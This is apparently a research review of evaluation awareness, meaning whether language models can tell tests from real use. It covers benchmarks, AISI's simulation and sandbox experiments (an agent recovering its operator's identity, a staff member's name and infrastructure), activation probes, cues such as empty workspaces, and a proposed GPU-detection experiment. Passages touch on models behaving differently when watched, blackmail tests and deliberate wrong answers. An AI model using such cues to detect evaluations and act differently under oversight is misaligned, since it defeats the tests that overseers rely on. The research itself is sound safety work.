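Needham and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for evaluation awareness from 1,000 transcripts drawn from 61 sources. They asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from a test or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

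These scores are AUROCs, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To calculate an AUROC, researchers need a number s for each transcript that shows how test-like the model finds it. If someone picks one test and one real conversation at random, then

AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ P(s_test = s_real).

A model with an AUROC of 0.83 ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real conversation about 83% of the time, counting each tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

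AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. Suppose a model gives two tests 0.6 and 0.4, and two real conversations 0.4 and 0.2. Of the four ways to pair a test with a real conversation, the test has the higher number in three and ties in the fourth. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. A question that mentions evaluation may make the model more suspicious of everything, but if this adds 0.2 to all four numbers, the AUROC stays the same. Li and colleagues chose the measure for this reason, but they accept that it helps only partly, because the question might raise suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

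One benchmark measures how well models can tell tests from real use. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and includes newer tests than a 2025 benchmark. A model answers up to five closed questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

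Some of this success could come from crude clues. About 76% of the tests were chats rather than agent sessions, compared with 56% of the real transcripts. Labeling every chat a test and every agent session real would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.60. The models clearly did better than that, but by a smaller margin than they beat chance (0.5).

The results also depend on the questions. Needham and colleagues picked five that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 and looked for the best combination for each model. They found that using a fixed set instead could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. A model can also give opposite answers to two questions about the same transcript. For transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motivation was to measure a model's performance, but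 nearly always answered that the transcripts came from a test. Both answers are reasonable, since the benchmarks turn realistic jobs into test questions. A model may therefore have no single belief about whether it is being tested.

Which model wrote a transcript also affects how test-like it seems to other models. When six models judged real conversations from each of the six, all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the least test-like. The identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Most of this effect came from writing style, and replacing a conversation's last nine messages with new ones from the judging model didn't remove it. Bai and colleagues found that models are poor at naming the author of a text, but style evidently affects what they take to be a test. Researchers who collect real conversations mostly from one model may therefore measure reactions to that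 model's style.

### Clues in the task and clues in the setting

Both the task itself and an unrealistic setting can suggest to a model that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tried to separate these two cues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They were testing whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research.

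In tests like this, a second model plays the user and makes up the tools' results. The team started from Petri, Anthropic's open-source software for such simulations, but found that the second model often invented suspiciously convenient tools or tool outputs that looked fake. So they built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with the same kinds of tools and the same way of managing long conversations.

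To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Because the tasks matched, models could identify the test only from its setting. The researchers then showed each model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did slightly worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulated sessions contained opportunities for sabotage instead of ordinary tasks, every model judged them more test-like than real use.

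This suggests that a good simulation can remove most of the clues in the setting, but writing style may have skewed the comparison. The real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions that it had produced itself. Li and colleagues found that writing style affects such judgements, so a model might have noticed something artificial about the simulation and still scored near 50% because the style of the real sessions offset it.

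Clues in the task are harder to remove. Souly and colleagues argue that these clues do no harm when the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. But many of the dangerous tasks that evaluators care about don't yet occur in real use, so a model that knew how companies use it could reasonably suspect a test as soon as it read the instructions.

AISI later tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that all of them could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked. This is compatible with the near-chance results, which were for ordinary tasks.

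### What a model says when nobody asks

In all of these experiments, researchers ask the model directly, which shows what it can recognise. Evaluators also want to know whether the model recognises during a test that it is being tested, without being asked. They usually search its reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested.

The two methods gave opposite trends for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes AISI's summary of three working days of testing on an early snapshot. AISI later confirmed that the snapshot seemed representative of the final model.

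| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The rows after the first suggest that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than its predecessor but mentioned them less. The first row alone could give the impression that it recognised them less often.

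The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. A model that had only become more likely to answer "evaluation" would also catch more tests, but it would mislabel more real conversations as tests, and AISI's summary doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The comparison of two conversations avoids this problem because exactly one of them is a test. The improvement there, from 72% to 80%, is evidence of better recognition, but it is much smaller.

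Rates of unprompted remarks about testing depend heavily on the test. In AISI's earlier case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 11.4% in the table. The rate also depends on how researchers count. The model running the simulation can rewind the conversation and try a different approach when the tested model becomes suspicious, so a single session may have several branches, and researchers can count the last branch, any branch, or the average. Apollo Research, another outside tester, observed so many remarks about testing from early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment.

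Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test at the time, because the question itself may make it consider the possibility. The figures for Opus 4.6 are therefore consistent with the model silently recognising the test while taking it, or not considering the possibility until AISI asked.

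### Looking for recognition in the activations

Researchers might be able to tell from a model's activations whether it takes a prompt to be a test, without asking it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried this with six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction in activation space. The further a new prompt's activations lie along this direction, the more test-like they are.

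They used the direction to separate real chatbot conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. For every model, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, though at some layers it fell below chance. They then had the models answer 1,000 MASK questions three times each, and GPT-5.4 scored each response from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (a strategic response to being tested). Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of the responses scored 0.

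So a distinction between tests and real use was present in the activations but hardly ever appeared in the text. It is less clear what the distinction consists of, because MASK questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and wording as well as purpose. A direction that responds to exam-like wording would also separate the two, and the researchers' comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out.

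Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the questions whose activations looked most test-like were the ones that led to remarks about testing. The connection was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.19 at any layer of any model. Some of this weakness comes from ties, because when about 95% of the scores are 0, even a perfect match would give a correlation of only about 0.4 if each response is counted separately. But random directions did almost as well, reaching 0.13 for Qwen3-32B, the model with the highest correlation.

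Pushing the activations towards the test-like side during generation made the models more likely to write about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the 0-to-3 scale, even though natural variation along this direction predicts very little.

Anthropic did a similar experiment in reverse on Opus 4.6, weakening several directions associated with tests. Weakening one of them reduced remarks about testing and moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, mainly cooperation with harmful requests from users and operators. Random directions had much smaller effects. This is evidence that the model used the information. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may instead be part of how the model recognises attempts to misuse it, in which case it would also help in real use. In three other tests, including one that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, misbehaviour stayed near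 zero whatever the researchers weakened.

For the blackmail test, Anthropic also estimated how often the model recognised the test without saying so. It used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and found very high rates. But the counting rule was generous. The team sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the oracle's output for any of them suggested awareness of a test. If the oracle's output wrongly suggested awareness on 2% of tokens, independently of each other, this rule would count 64% of transcripts in which the model had not recognised the test.

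Nobody knows whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test, so there is no correct answer to check a probe or an oracle against. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a fictional company's X100 series of models, which write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. This is the same kind of out-of-context learning as in the Pangolin chatbot experiments. Further training taught the model to write the symbol in its answer without discussing the symbol or the test in its reasoning.

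When the system prompt identified it only as an X100 model, the model wrote the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU's exam questions and in 14.8% of its replies to real chatbot prompts. On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the rate was 5%. It rose to 94.3% when the system prompt described the task as an evaluation. The model therefore seems to write the symbol in response to the idea of evaluation, and not just to text that looks like exam questions.

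Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict from the activations whether the symbol would appear, using ten probes, an activation oracle and another interpretability method. None of them predicted it reliably. This gives less reason to trust Anthropic's high estimate, although Anthropic used its oracle on a different model. The symbol is also an imperfect label. In a set of agent tasks that included blackmail scenarios, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the system prompt stated outright that the model was being evaluated, so its absence there doesn't show that the model failed to understand this.

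### What an agent found in a sandbox

A model that can run commands can gather much more evidence about its deployment than a transcript provides. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Researchers placed it in a sandbox on AISI's research platform, where it initially had no access to outside networks except through internal connections to language models. They told it to use its tools to learn as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed.

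| What the agent found | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|
| The organisation was AISI | Domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates |
| The full name of the AISI employee operating it | A username in the sandbox's network settings |
| The cloud provider and the specific hardware | Hardware identifiers and version strings |
| How the platform passed requests to language models | The agent's own configuration files |
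| A timeline of AISI's research themes | A list of over a thousand names of fine-tuned models |
| It was in a sandboxed evaluation | The nature of the deployment, plus what it knew about AISI's work |

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

The agent found some of these facts in the data, more or less as it reported them, and inferred others by combining the data with what it already knew. It read the organisation's name in the domain names and the hardware specifications in the hardware identifiers. It inferred a full name from a username and a history of AISI's research from the list of models. Its conclusion that it was being evaluated depended on knowing what AISI does, which it had presumably learned from its training text.

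An operator who wants to hide a name can delete it wherever it occurs, but a model may still infer it from a combination of harmless details, as models did from distances in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with unnamed cities. Inferences can also be wrong in a way that direct readings usually can't. For example, another person might have had a similar username.

The hardware identifiers described the machine running the sandbox. The agent called a language model over the network, so the identifiers were not evidence about the chip that ran the model.

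This experiment shows what an agent can discover when told to look, but not how often agents look unprompted. An agent may also come across similar details during ordinary work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. Its developers noticed that one log file was called "events-usersim.jsonl", a name that would have disclosed that the customer was a simulator. They gave the agent access to its own log files individually, so that it never sees the folder containing this one.

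### Why an empty sandbox is also a clue

AISI warns that a model may still suspect a test if an operator removes everything that could identify the setting, because an empty environment can itself suggest one.

An empty workspace can be strong evidence that an agent is being tested, even if nothing the agent has read mentions a test. Suppose that 10% of its sessions are tests, and that 60% of test sandboxes have no old files, no command history and no trace of other users, while only 2% of real workspaces are that bare. Before the agent looks at its workspace, the odds of a test are 1 to 9. An empty workspace is 30 times as likely in a test as in real use, so by Bayes' rule the odds become 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%. To draw this conclusion, the agent only needs to know roughly what real workspaces look like, and a model trained on large amounts of code and documentation may well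 know this.

How strongly a feature suggests a test depends on how much more common it is in tests than in real use. Deleting a revealing file helps if the remaining files look like those of an ordinary workspace. Deleting all the files removes the revealing names, but an empty workspace may be just as informative. To give the agent no evidence, the operator would have to make any given set of files as likely to appear in a test as in a real session. AISI came closer to this by copying the details of real use in its simulation of Claude Code.

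The way a prompt is written may also be evidence of a test, even if the prompt doesn't contain the word "test". Prompts with no spelling mistakes, no irrelevant details and exactly the information needed to answer them may be much more common in benchmarks than among real users. One question in *EvalDetectBench* asks whether an interaction seems to have arisen naturally, for instance because its phrasing is informal.

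### The date

An agent can usually read the date from its computer's clock, and an operator can write it into the prompt. Otherwise a model has to infer the date, and its training text points to one that is too early. Claude Opus 4.6's public web data ended in May 2025, so it was already about nine months out of date when Anthropic published the system card in February 2026.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests what year a model assumes it is, both by asking the model directly and by inferring the year from the tenses it uses. For example, continuing "In 2025, the company" with "launched" implies that 2025 is in the past, while "will launch" implies that it is in the future. After supervised fine-tuning, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data.

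But the two answers depend on different mechanisms. The sense of the present that affects a model's verb tenses develops in pretraining, where it is spread throughout the language the model learns. The answer to a direct question comes mainly from later training, and existing methods of updating that answer had little effect on the model's tenses. A model might therefore name the correct year and still write about last year's events as if they were in the future, so a correct answer doesn't show that it uses the date elsewhere. Similarly, the models that Izawa and colleagues trained to name their precision could answer "4-bit" without reliably recognising that this meant they were quantized.

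### Elapsed time

Elapsed time during a conversation is harder for a model to infer. A transformer's input includes the position of each token, but *ChronoState* (2026) notes that position isn't clock time. The network receives the same input whether the user replied after ten seconds or three days, unless the text contains a clue such as "good morning".

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes waiting for a user from generating text. No forward passes for the conversation take place while the model waits, so nothing inside it can measure the wait. While it generates, it could in principle estimate the time from the length of its output:

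elapsed time ≈ number of tokens / tokens per second.

At 50 tokens per second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds. To estimate that time, a model would have to know its speed, which depends on the serving stack and the batch load. In the example from *LLM-42*, a single request for deterministic output cut a server's speed by more than half. A model that had learned a typical speed from its training text would then underestimate the time by a factor of more than two.

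Operators can avoid the problem by adding a timestamp to each message. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether this helps 18 models use tools as people would expect, given how much time has passed. For example, somebody who asks about the weather three days after the last answer probably wants a new search. To check whether the models were simply bad at subtracting timestamps, the researchers also wrote the elapsed time into the message, as in "2 minutes passed". This made no difference for most models, and the few that improved did so by 1 to 4%. Most models therefore had trouble using the elapsed time appropriately, rather than calculating it.

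*ChronoState* tests a way to give a model the time without using text. The operator's system measures the seconds since some event, and a small added component feeds this number directly into the model's activations. The model learns to act differently on the same visible text depending on the number. To check that the model uses the number, the researchers replace it with zero or shuffle it between examples and see whether the actions change.

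An agent with a clock could also rearrange the formula to estimate its own speed. Suppose it runs a command that prints the time, writes 2,000 tokens, and prints the time again 40 seconds later. If the commands take very little time, it is generating about 50 tokens per second. Unlike the identifiers in AISI's sandbox, this is evidence about the machine that runs the model. But it is weak evidence about the type of chip, because a fast chip handling many requests may be no quicker than a slow chip handling few.

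## How to design a test

Researchers could test whether a language model can detect its chip by moving the model between two types of chip and checking whether its answer changes to match. We propose an experiment to test whether a model can tell two NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the A6000, apart when only their arithmetic differs. Most of the methods come from earlier studies that used them for other purposes.

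### Setting up the question

The model could be Llama-3.1-8B, because Zhang and colleagues identified these two GPUs from its logits with 100% accuracy. They used the 16-bit format FP16. BF16 may suit the test better because it rounds more coarsely, but the researchers would first have to repeat the logit test in that format. If a classifier can't separate the machines even with the logits, we would learn very little from the model's failure to do so. Repeating the test would take little compute, since Zhang and colleagues needed only 256 requests, or about 60,000 tokens, for each platform.

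The prompt tells the model that it is running on an A100 or an A6000, that both are equally likely, and that it must choose one. After picking the wording, the software chooses at random, with equal odds, which GPU will process the prompt. This choice doesn't depend on the wording, so each GPU has a prior probability of 1/2 for every prompt.

Izawa and colleagues scored their trained models by adding up the log probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer c to a prompt x:

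S(c) = Σ log P(c_t | x, c_1 … c_(t−1)).

The answer with the higher total log-probability, summed over all its tokens, counts as the model's choice. The first token isn't enough on its own, because its probability often disagrees with what the model goes on to write. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, so both answers should have the same number of tokens. For example, the prompt could assign each GPU a one-letter code and swap the codes at random.

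### Closing the other routes

A model might name its GPU correctly because of its training text, its prompt, its own output or its arithmetic. To test whether a model can identify its GPU from its arithmetic, researchers have to rule out the other three explanations.

Randomly assigning the model to an A100 or an A6000 with equal probability prevents it from beating chance using training text alone. The model may have read that data centres use far more A100s than A6000s, but this makes it favour "A100" equally on both machines, so it will still be right half the time.

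The researchers remove all tools and check that both machines receive exactly the same tokens, so that the prompt can't reveal which machine the model is running on. A server that automatically adds its name or the time to the prompt would ruin the test.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* controls for the model's own output by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. Because the visible text stayed the same, it couldn't explain a change in the score. The models repeated the sentence correctly 93.7% of the time on average. We would avoid the remaining failures by writing the fixed text into the model's turn ourselves. The model then has to answer immediately, without reasoning.

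The test can include a separate set of trials that, unlike the others, let the model write a few hundred words before it answers. If accuracy rises only in these trials, the model is getting its information from its own text.

The batch size, inference engine and library versions should be the same on both machines. Even then, the software may choose different kernels for the two GPUs, so success would show that the model can distinguish the two serving stacks, but not which part of the stack made the difference.

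### A control with identical numbers

The researchers should also run the whole experiment on two machines that give bit-identical results (an equivalence class). The model then has no difference to detect, so its accuracy should be 50%, apart from chance variation. If it scores higher than chance can explain, information about which machine it is running on must be leaking into the test some other way.

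For example, suppose one GPU is slower and long prompts sometimes time out on it. If the researchers discard failed trials, the long prompts that remain will mostly be from the faster GPU. The model could then use prompt length as a clue, even though the coin was fair.

The easiest control would be two A100s, one falsely labelled "A6000". Izawa and colleagues did something similar with identical copies of a model. But two A100s run at the same speed, so they wouldn't reveal the timeout problem. The RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti might be better, if the researchers can confirm that these cards give identical logits for a language model as well as for image classifiers. They would also need a smaller model, because eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes and the 2080 Ti has only 11.

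In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compares this kind of control to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading twice for one object. He also recommends checking the scale against known weights. To measure how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, he trained models on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. In our test, the known weights could be numerical changes of different sizes, starting with 4-bit quantization. A trained adapter can report that change, so if ours failed to, we would know that something was wrong with the test.

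### Usable information

A GPU's identity may be present in a network's activations in a form that the network can't read. Mutual information doesn't capture this limit, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but someone who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it.

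Their definition starts with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. Each predictor f takes some evidence x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) for any f in V.

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the predictor sees no evidence. The usable information is the difference between them:

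I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals the mutual information. V must also allow predictors to ignore the evidence, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

In our test, Y is the GPU, and H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit because a coin flip determines which GPU we use. V could be the set of linear probes or the set of models that an adapter can produce. The same activations may provide 0.9 bits of information about Y with one choice of V and none with another.

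Computation can increase usable information, though it can't increase mutual information. Decrypting a message adds no information, but it lets an ordinary reader understand the message. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues split each logit into three whole numbers, they added no information about the GPU but made the existing information easier for a simple classifier to use.

### Scoring answers in bits

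To measure usable information, the researchers need the probability q that the model gives to the correct GPU. They can compute it from the totals for the two answers:

q = e^S(correct) / (e^S(correct) + e^S(wrong)).

The score for the trial is log₂(q / 0.5). A model that says 50% scores 0, and one that is certain and right scores 1 bit.

Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 55% and is right 55% of the time. It scores +0.138 bits when right and −0.152 bits when wrong, which averages to 0.007 bits per trial.

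If the model were right just as often but always claimed to be 90% sure, it would score +0.85 bits for each right answer and −2.32 for each wrong one, averaging −0.58. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information for a single answer can be negative when a model would do better by ignoring its input. A negative average might mean only that the model is overconfident. To check this, the researchers can use separate trials to measure how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence, then replace its probabilities with those rates before computing the score.

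Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an estimate of usable information from N samples can be from the true value. One part of the limit is

2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where B is the largest size of any log probability and 2δ is the chance that the limit fails. With B = 1 and δ = 0.025, making this part as small as 0.007 bits takes more than a million samples. The proof covers every possible distribution, so it is very cautious. For an effect this small, it is more practical to test whether the model beats 50% on new prompts.

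### How many trials

Let n be the number of trials, p₀ = 0.5 the accuracy of guessing, and p₁ the accuracy that we want to be able to detect. The usual approximation is

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The number 1.645 limits the chance of a false success to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| True accuracy | Trials needed | Information per trial |
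|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 15,500 | 0.0003 bits |
| 55% | about 620 | 0.007 bits |
| 60% | about 150 | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | about 23 | 0.19 bits |

The trials in each row provide 4 to 5 bits of information in total. Halving the distance from 50% quarters the information per trial, so detecting the difference takes four times as many trials.

A result of exactly 50% in 620 trials would also be useful, because it would make a true accuracy above about 53.3% unlikely, which limits the information to about 0.003 bits per trial. Kaplan recommends reporting such a limit whenever a test finds no effect, so readers can tell how large an effect the test might have missed.

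The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but rewordings of one question are not. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. A similar increase in our test would require nine times as many trials, or about 5,600.

Researchers need to ask many different questions and count each one once, however often they repeat or reword it. This matters more here than in most tests because the machines are deterministic. Suppose one wording leaves the model almost evenly split between "A100" and "A6000", and rounding happens to tip it towards the right answer on each GPU. If the researchers repeat that prompt 620 times, the model will be right every time, by luck. Kaplan uses six rewordings of each question and counts them as one.

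Scoring by probability also helps, because a shift from 50.1% to 49.9% barely changes the score. At temperature zero, the same shift would flip the answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for a related reason. In his example of true-or-false questions, doing so triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling can't remove.

The researchers could also send each prompt to both GPUs. This greatly reduces the number of trials needed, but only if few answers change for reasons unrelated to the hardware. When the model gives the same answer on both GPUs, exactly one is right, so only the pairs in which the answer changes are informative. Suppose the answer changes in 10% of pairs and both answers are right each time, which gives an accuracy of 55%. Fifty pairs would produce about five changes, and the chance of getting all five right by luck is 1 in 32. If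 the answer instead changes in half of all pairs and both answers are right in 60% of those, the accuracy is also 55%, but the researchers need about 306 pairs, or 612 trials.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library, can estimate sample sizes by simulation when results are related. It also corrects for testing several models at once. Without that correction, a team testing ten models with no ability would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one apparent success.

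### What to compare the model with

The basic comparison is between the network's accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most likely GPU under the prior. In our test this baseline is 50%, the same as chance. If the researchers copied a real fleet in which one GPU was more common, the baseline would rise to that GPU's share. Only accuracy above that baseline, or a better score in bits than the prior's, would then be evidence of detection.

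An outside classifier should receive the model's logits from the fixed text before the answer. If the classifier succeeds and the model fails, the information reached the model's output layer but the model couldn't use it. The classifier must not see the answer itself, because it could copy a correct one.

If a probe on the activations succeeds and the model fails, the activations contain the information but the model lacks a way to report it. The model can also succeed where a linear probe fails, because it can combine its activations in ways that the probe can't. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how to measure such gaps as the information, in bits, that one source adds for an observer who already has another. Researchers could use this measure to test whether a probe gets information from the activations that isn't already available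 in the logits.

Researchers can test whether the information the probe detects affects the answer by copying one layer's activations from a run on the A6000 into a run on the A100. If the answer often changes to "A6000", the model uses the signal in those activations. If it doesn't, the model may ignore the signal or may rely on rounding in later layers, which still run on the A100. Repeating the test at each layer would help distinguish these two explanations.

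A second model should get the same prompt and text and answer the same question about the first. Song and colleagues used this comparison for temperature. In our test, the second model runs on one machine throughout, so the coin flip can't affect its arithmetic. If the first model does better, it has access to information that a reader of the text lacks.

Researchers should also train any probe or adapter with shuffled labels, assigning "A100" and "A6000" to the training examples at random. Its accuracy on new prompts should then fall to 50%. If it doesn't, information is leaking from the training examples into the test. The prompts must be new because a classifier can memorise what each machine outputs for a given input. Zhang and colleagues tested their image classifiers on the same images they had used for training, which suits an analyst who can choose the inputs but would prove very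 little for our question.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* also shows why a random condition is useful when the model gets feedback. One group of sessions rewarded positive sentiment in the activations, another rewarded negative sentiment, and a third gave random scores. For film reviews, sentiment became more positive over the turns in all three groups. With only the first group, the researchers might have concluded that the models were learning to control their activations. If our trials included feedback, we would need sessions with random feedback too.

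### More observations and unfamiliar hardware

If each answer is right 55% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote over answers from the same machine has the following accuracy.

| Answers combined | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 401 | 98% |

A curve that levels off early would suggest that the model keeps making the same mistakes, so extra answers add little new evidence.

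The researchers can compare this curve with one in which the model reads 25 or 101 different texts on one machine and answers once at the end. If the majority vote improves with more texts but the single answer doesn't, each text provides some evidence but the model isn't combining the evidence across texts.

A model could succeed just by recognising its usual numbers and answering "A6000" whenever they look different. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in tests of whether models can detect changes to their activations. To check for this, our test could include some trials on an A100 with a different batch size, which also changes the logits. A model that recognises the A100 should still answer "A100" on these trials, while one that detects only a difference from normal will answer "A6000".

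To test an adapter on GPUs it wasn't trained on, researchers need a question whose answers also apply to those GPUs. An adapter trained to say "A100" or "A6000" can't name a third GPU, but it could learn to name a GPU's generation. The A100 and A40 belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, and the L40S and L40 to its Ada generation. Researchers could train the adapter on the A100 and L40S, then test it on the A40 and L40. They should also leave one attention kernel out of training, because the adapter might otherwise learn each combination of GPU and software separately. Izawa and colleagues' adapter failed this kind of test when they changed the quantization method.

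### Training runs that test the theory

The loss-reduction identity implies that training rewards a network for detecting its hardware only if the hardware helps predict something. To test this, researchers could train three sets of small language models that differ only in how the hardware varies. Simulating the rounding would be cheaper than using real chips, and Zhang and colleagues also began with emulated number formats.

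The models in the constant set train on one simulated chip. Those in the varied set train on two, which alternate at random and have no effect on the text. Those in the consequential set also train on two, but the chip determines one word in each document, such as "red" on one and "blue" on the other. Knowing the chip would reduce the loss on that word by up to 1 bit.

After training, the researchers give every model an identical adapter and count how many labelled examples each model needs to learn to identify the chip. For the constant set, this requires running the models on the second chip for the first time.

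| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary pretrained model can't name its GPU from its arithmetic | It beats 50% in the main test, while the control on identical machines stays at 50% |
| Varying the chip without consequences doesn't teach a model to detect it | The varied set needs far fewer labelled examples than the constant set |
| A model learns to detect the chip when this improves its predictions | In the consequential set, the loss on the coloured word stays at 1 bit, although a probe can identify the chip |
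| A model trained on some GPUs fails on unfamiliar ones | It names the generation of the A40 and L40 correctly more than half the time |
| A model has no advantage in judging text it wrote itself | It identifies the GPU behind its own text more accurately than other models do |

These results could show that the identity is a poor guide to what networks learn, although they couldn't disprove it, since it is a theorem. For example, if the varied set did well, the ability to detect hardware would have developed without any reward.

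### Problems that would remain

The wording of the question could hide an ability or create the appearance of one. When Li and colleagues chose the best combination of questions for each model, they used only a fifth of their transcripts, and for four models they checked the chosen questions on held-out transcripts. This matters because there are 21,699 ways to choose up to five questions from their list of 20, and some will do well by luck. If we tried 20 wordings of our question on 124 trials each, a model that only guessed would score about 58% on its best wording. We must therefore settle the wording before the 620 main trials begin.

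False reports are less of a problem because the score depends only on which of two permitted answers the model chooses, not on its explanations. A model might write that it can sense the A6000's tensor cores, but this wouldn't affect its score. It might also reply that it has no access to its hardware, much as Comșa and Shanahan's Gemini model denied having a temperature at all, and that reply may well be correct. The test can still be scored because it compares the probabilities of the two permitted answers, whatever the model would have written.

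A model could also have the information and not reveal it. If it deliberately gave wrong answers, its accuracy might fall to 45%, which is as informative as 55%. The test above detects only accuracies over 50%, and testing for deviations in both directions would take about 780 trials instead of 620. If the model instead answered at random, its answers would reveal nothing. A probe might then show that the information was available, but not whether the model used it for anything else.

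Kaplan's results suggest that reasoning can hide a change too. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which normally reasons before it answers, on increasing shares of harmful medical advice. Its activations shifted steadily, but its answers barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%. When he switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too. He measured the model's tendencies, not its knowledge, so a model's report about its hardware might behave differently. Still, it would be worth running our test with and without reasoning. The trials with reasoning would also need the comparison with another model, because the model reads the text its reasoning produces.
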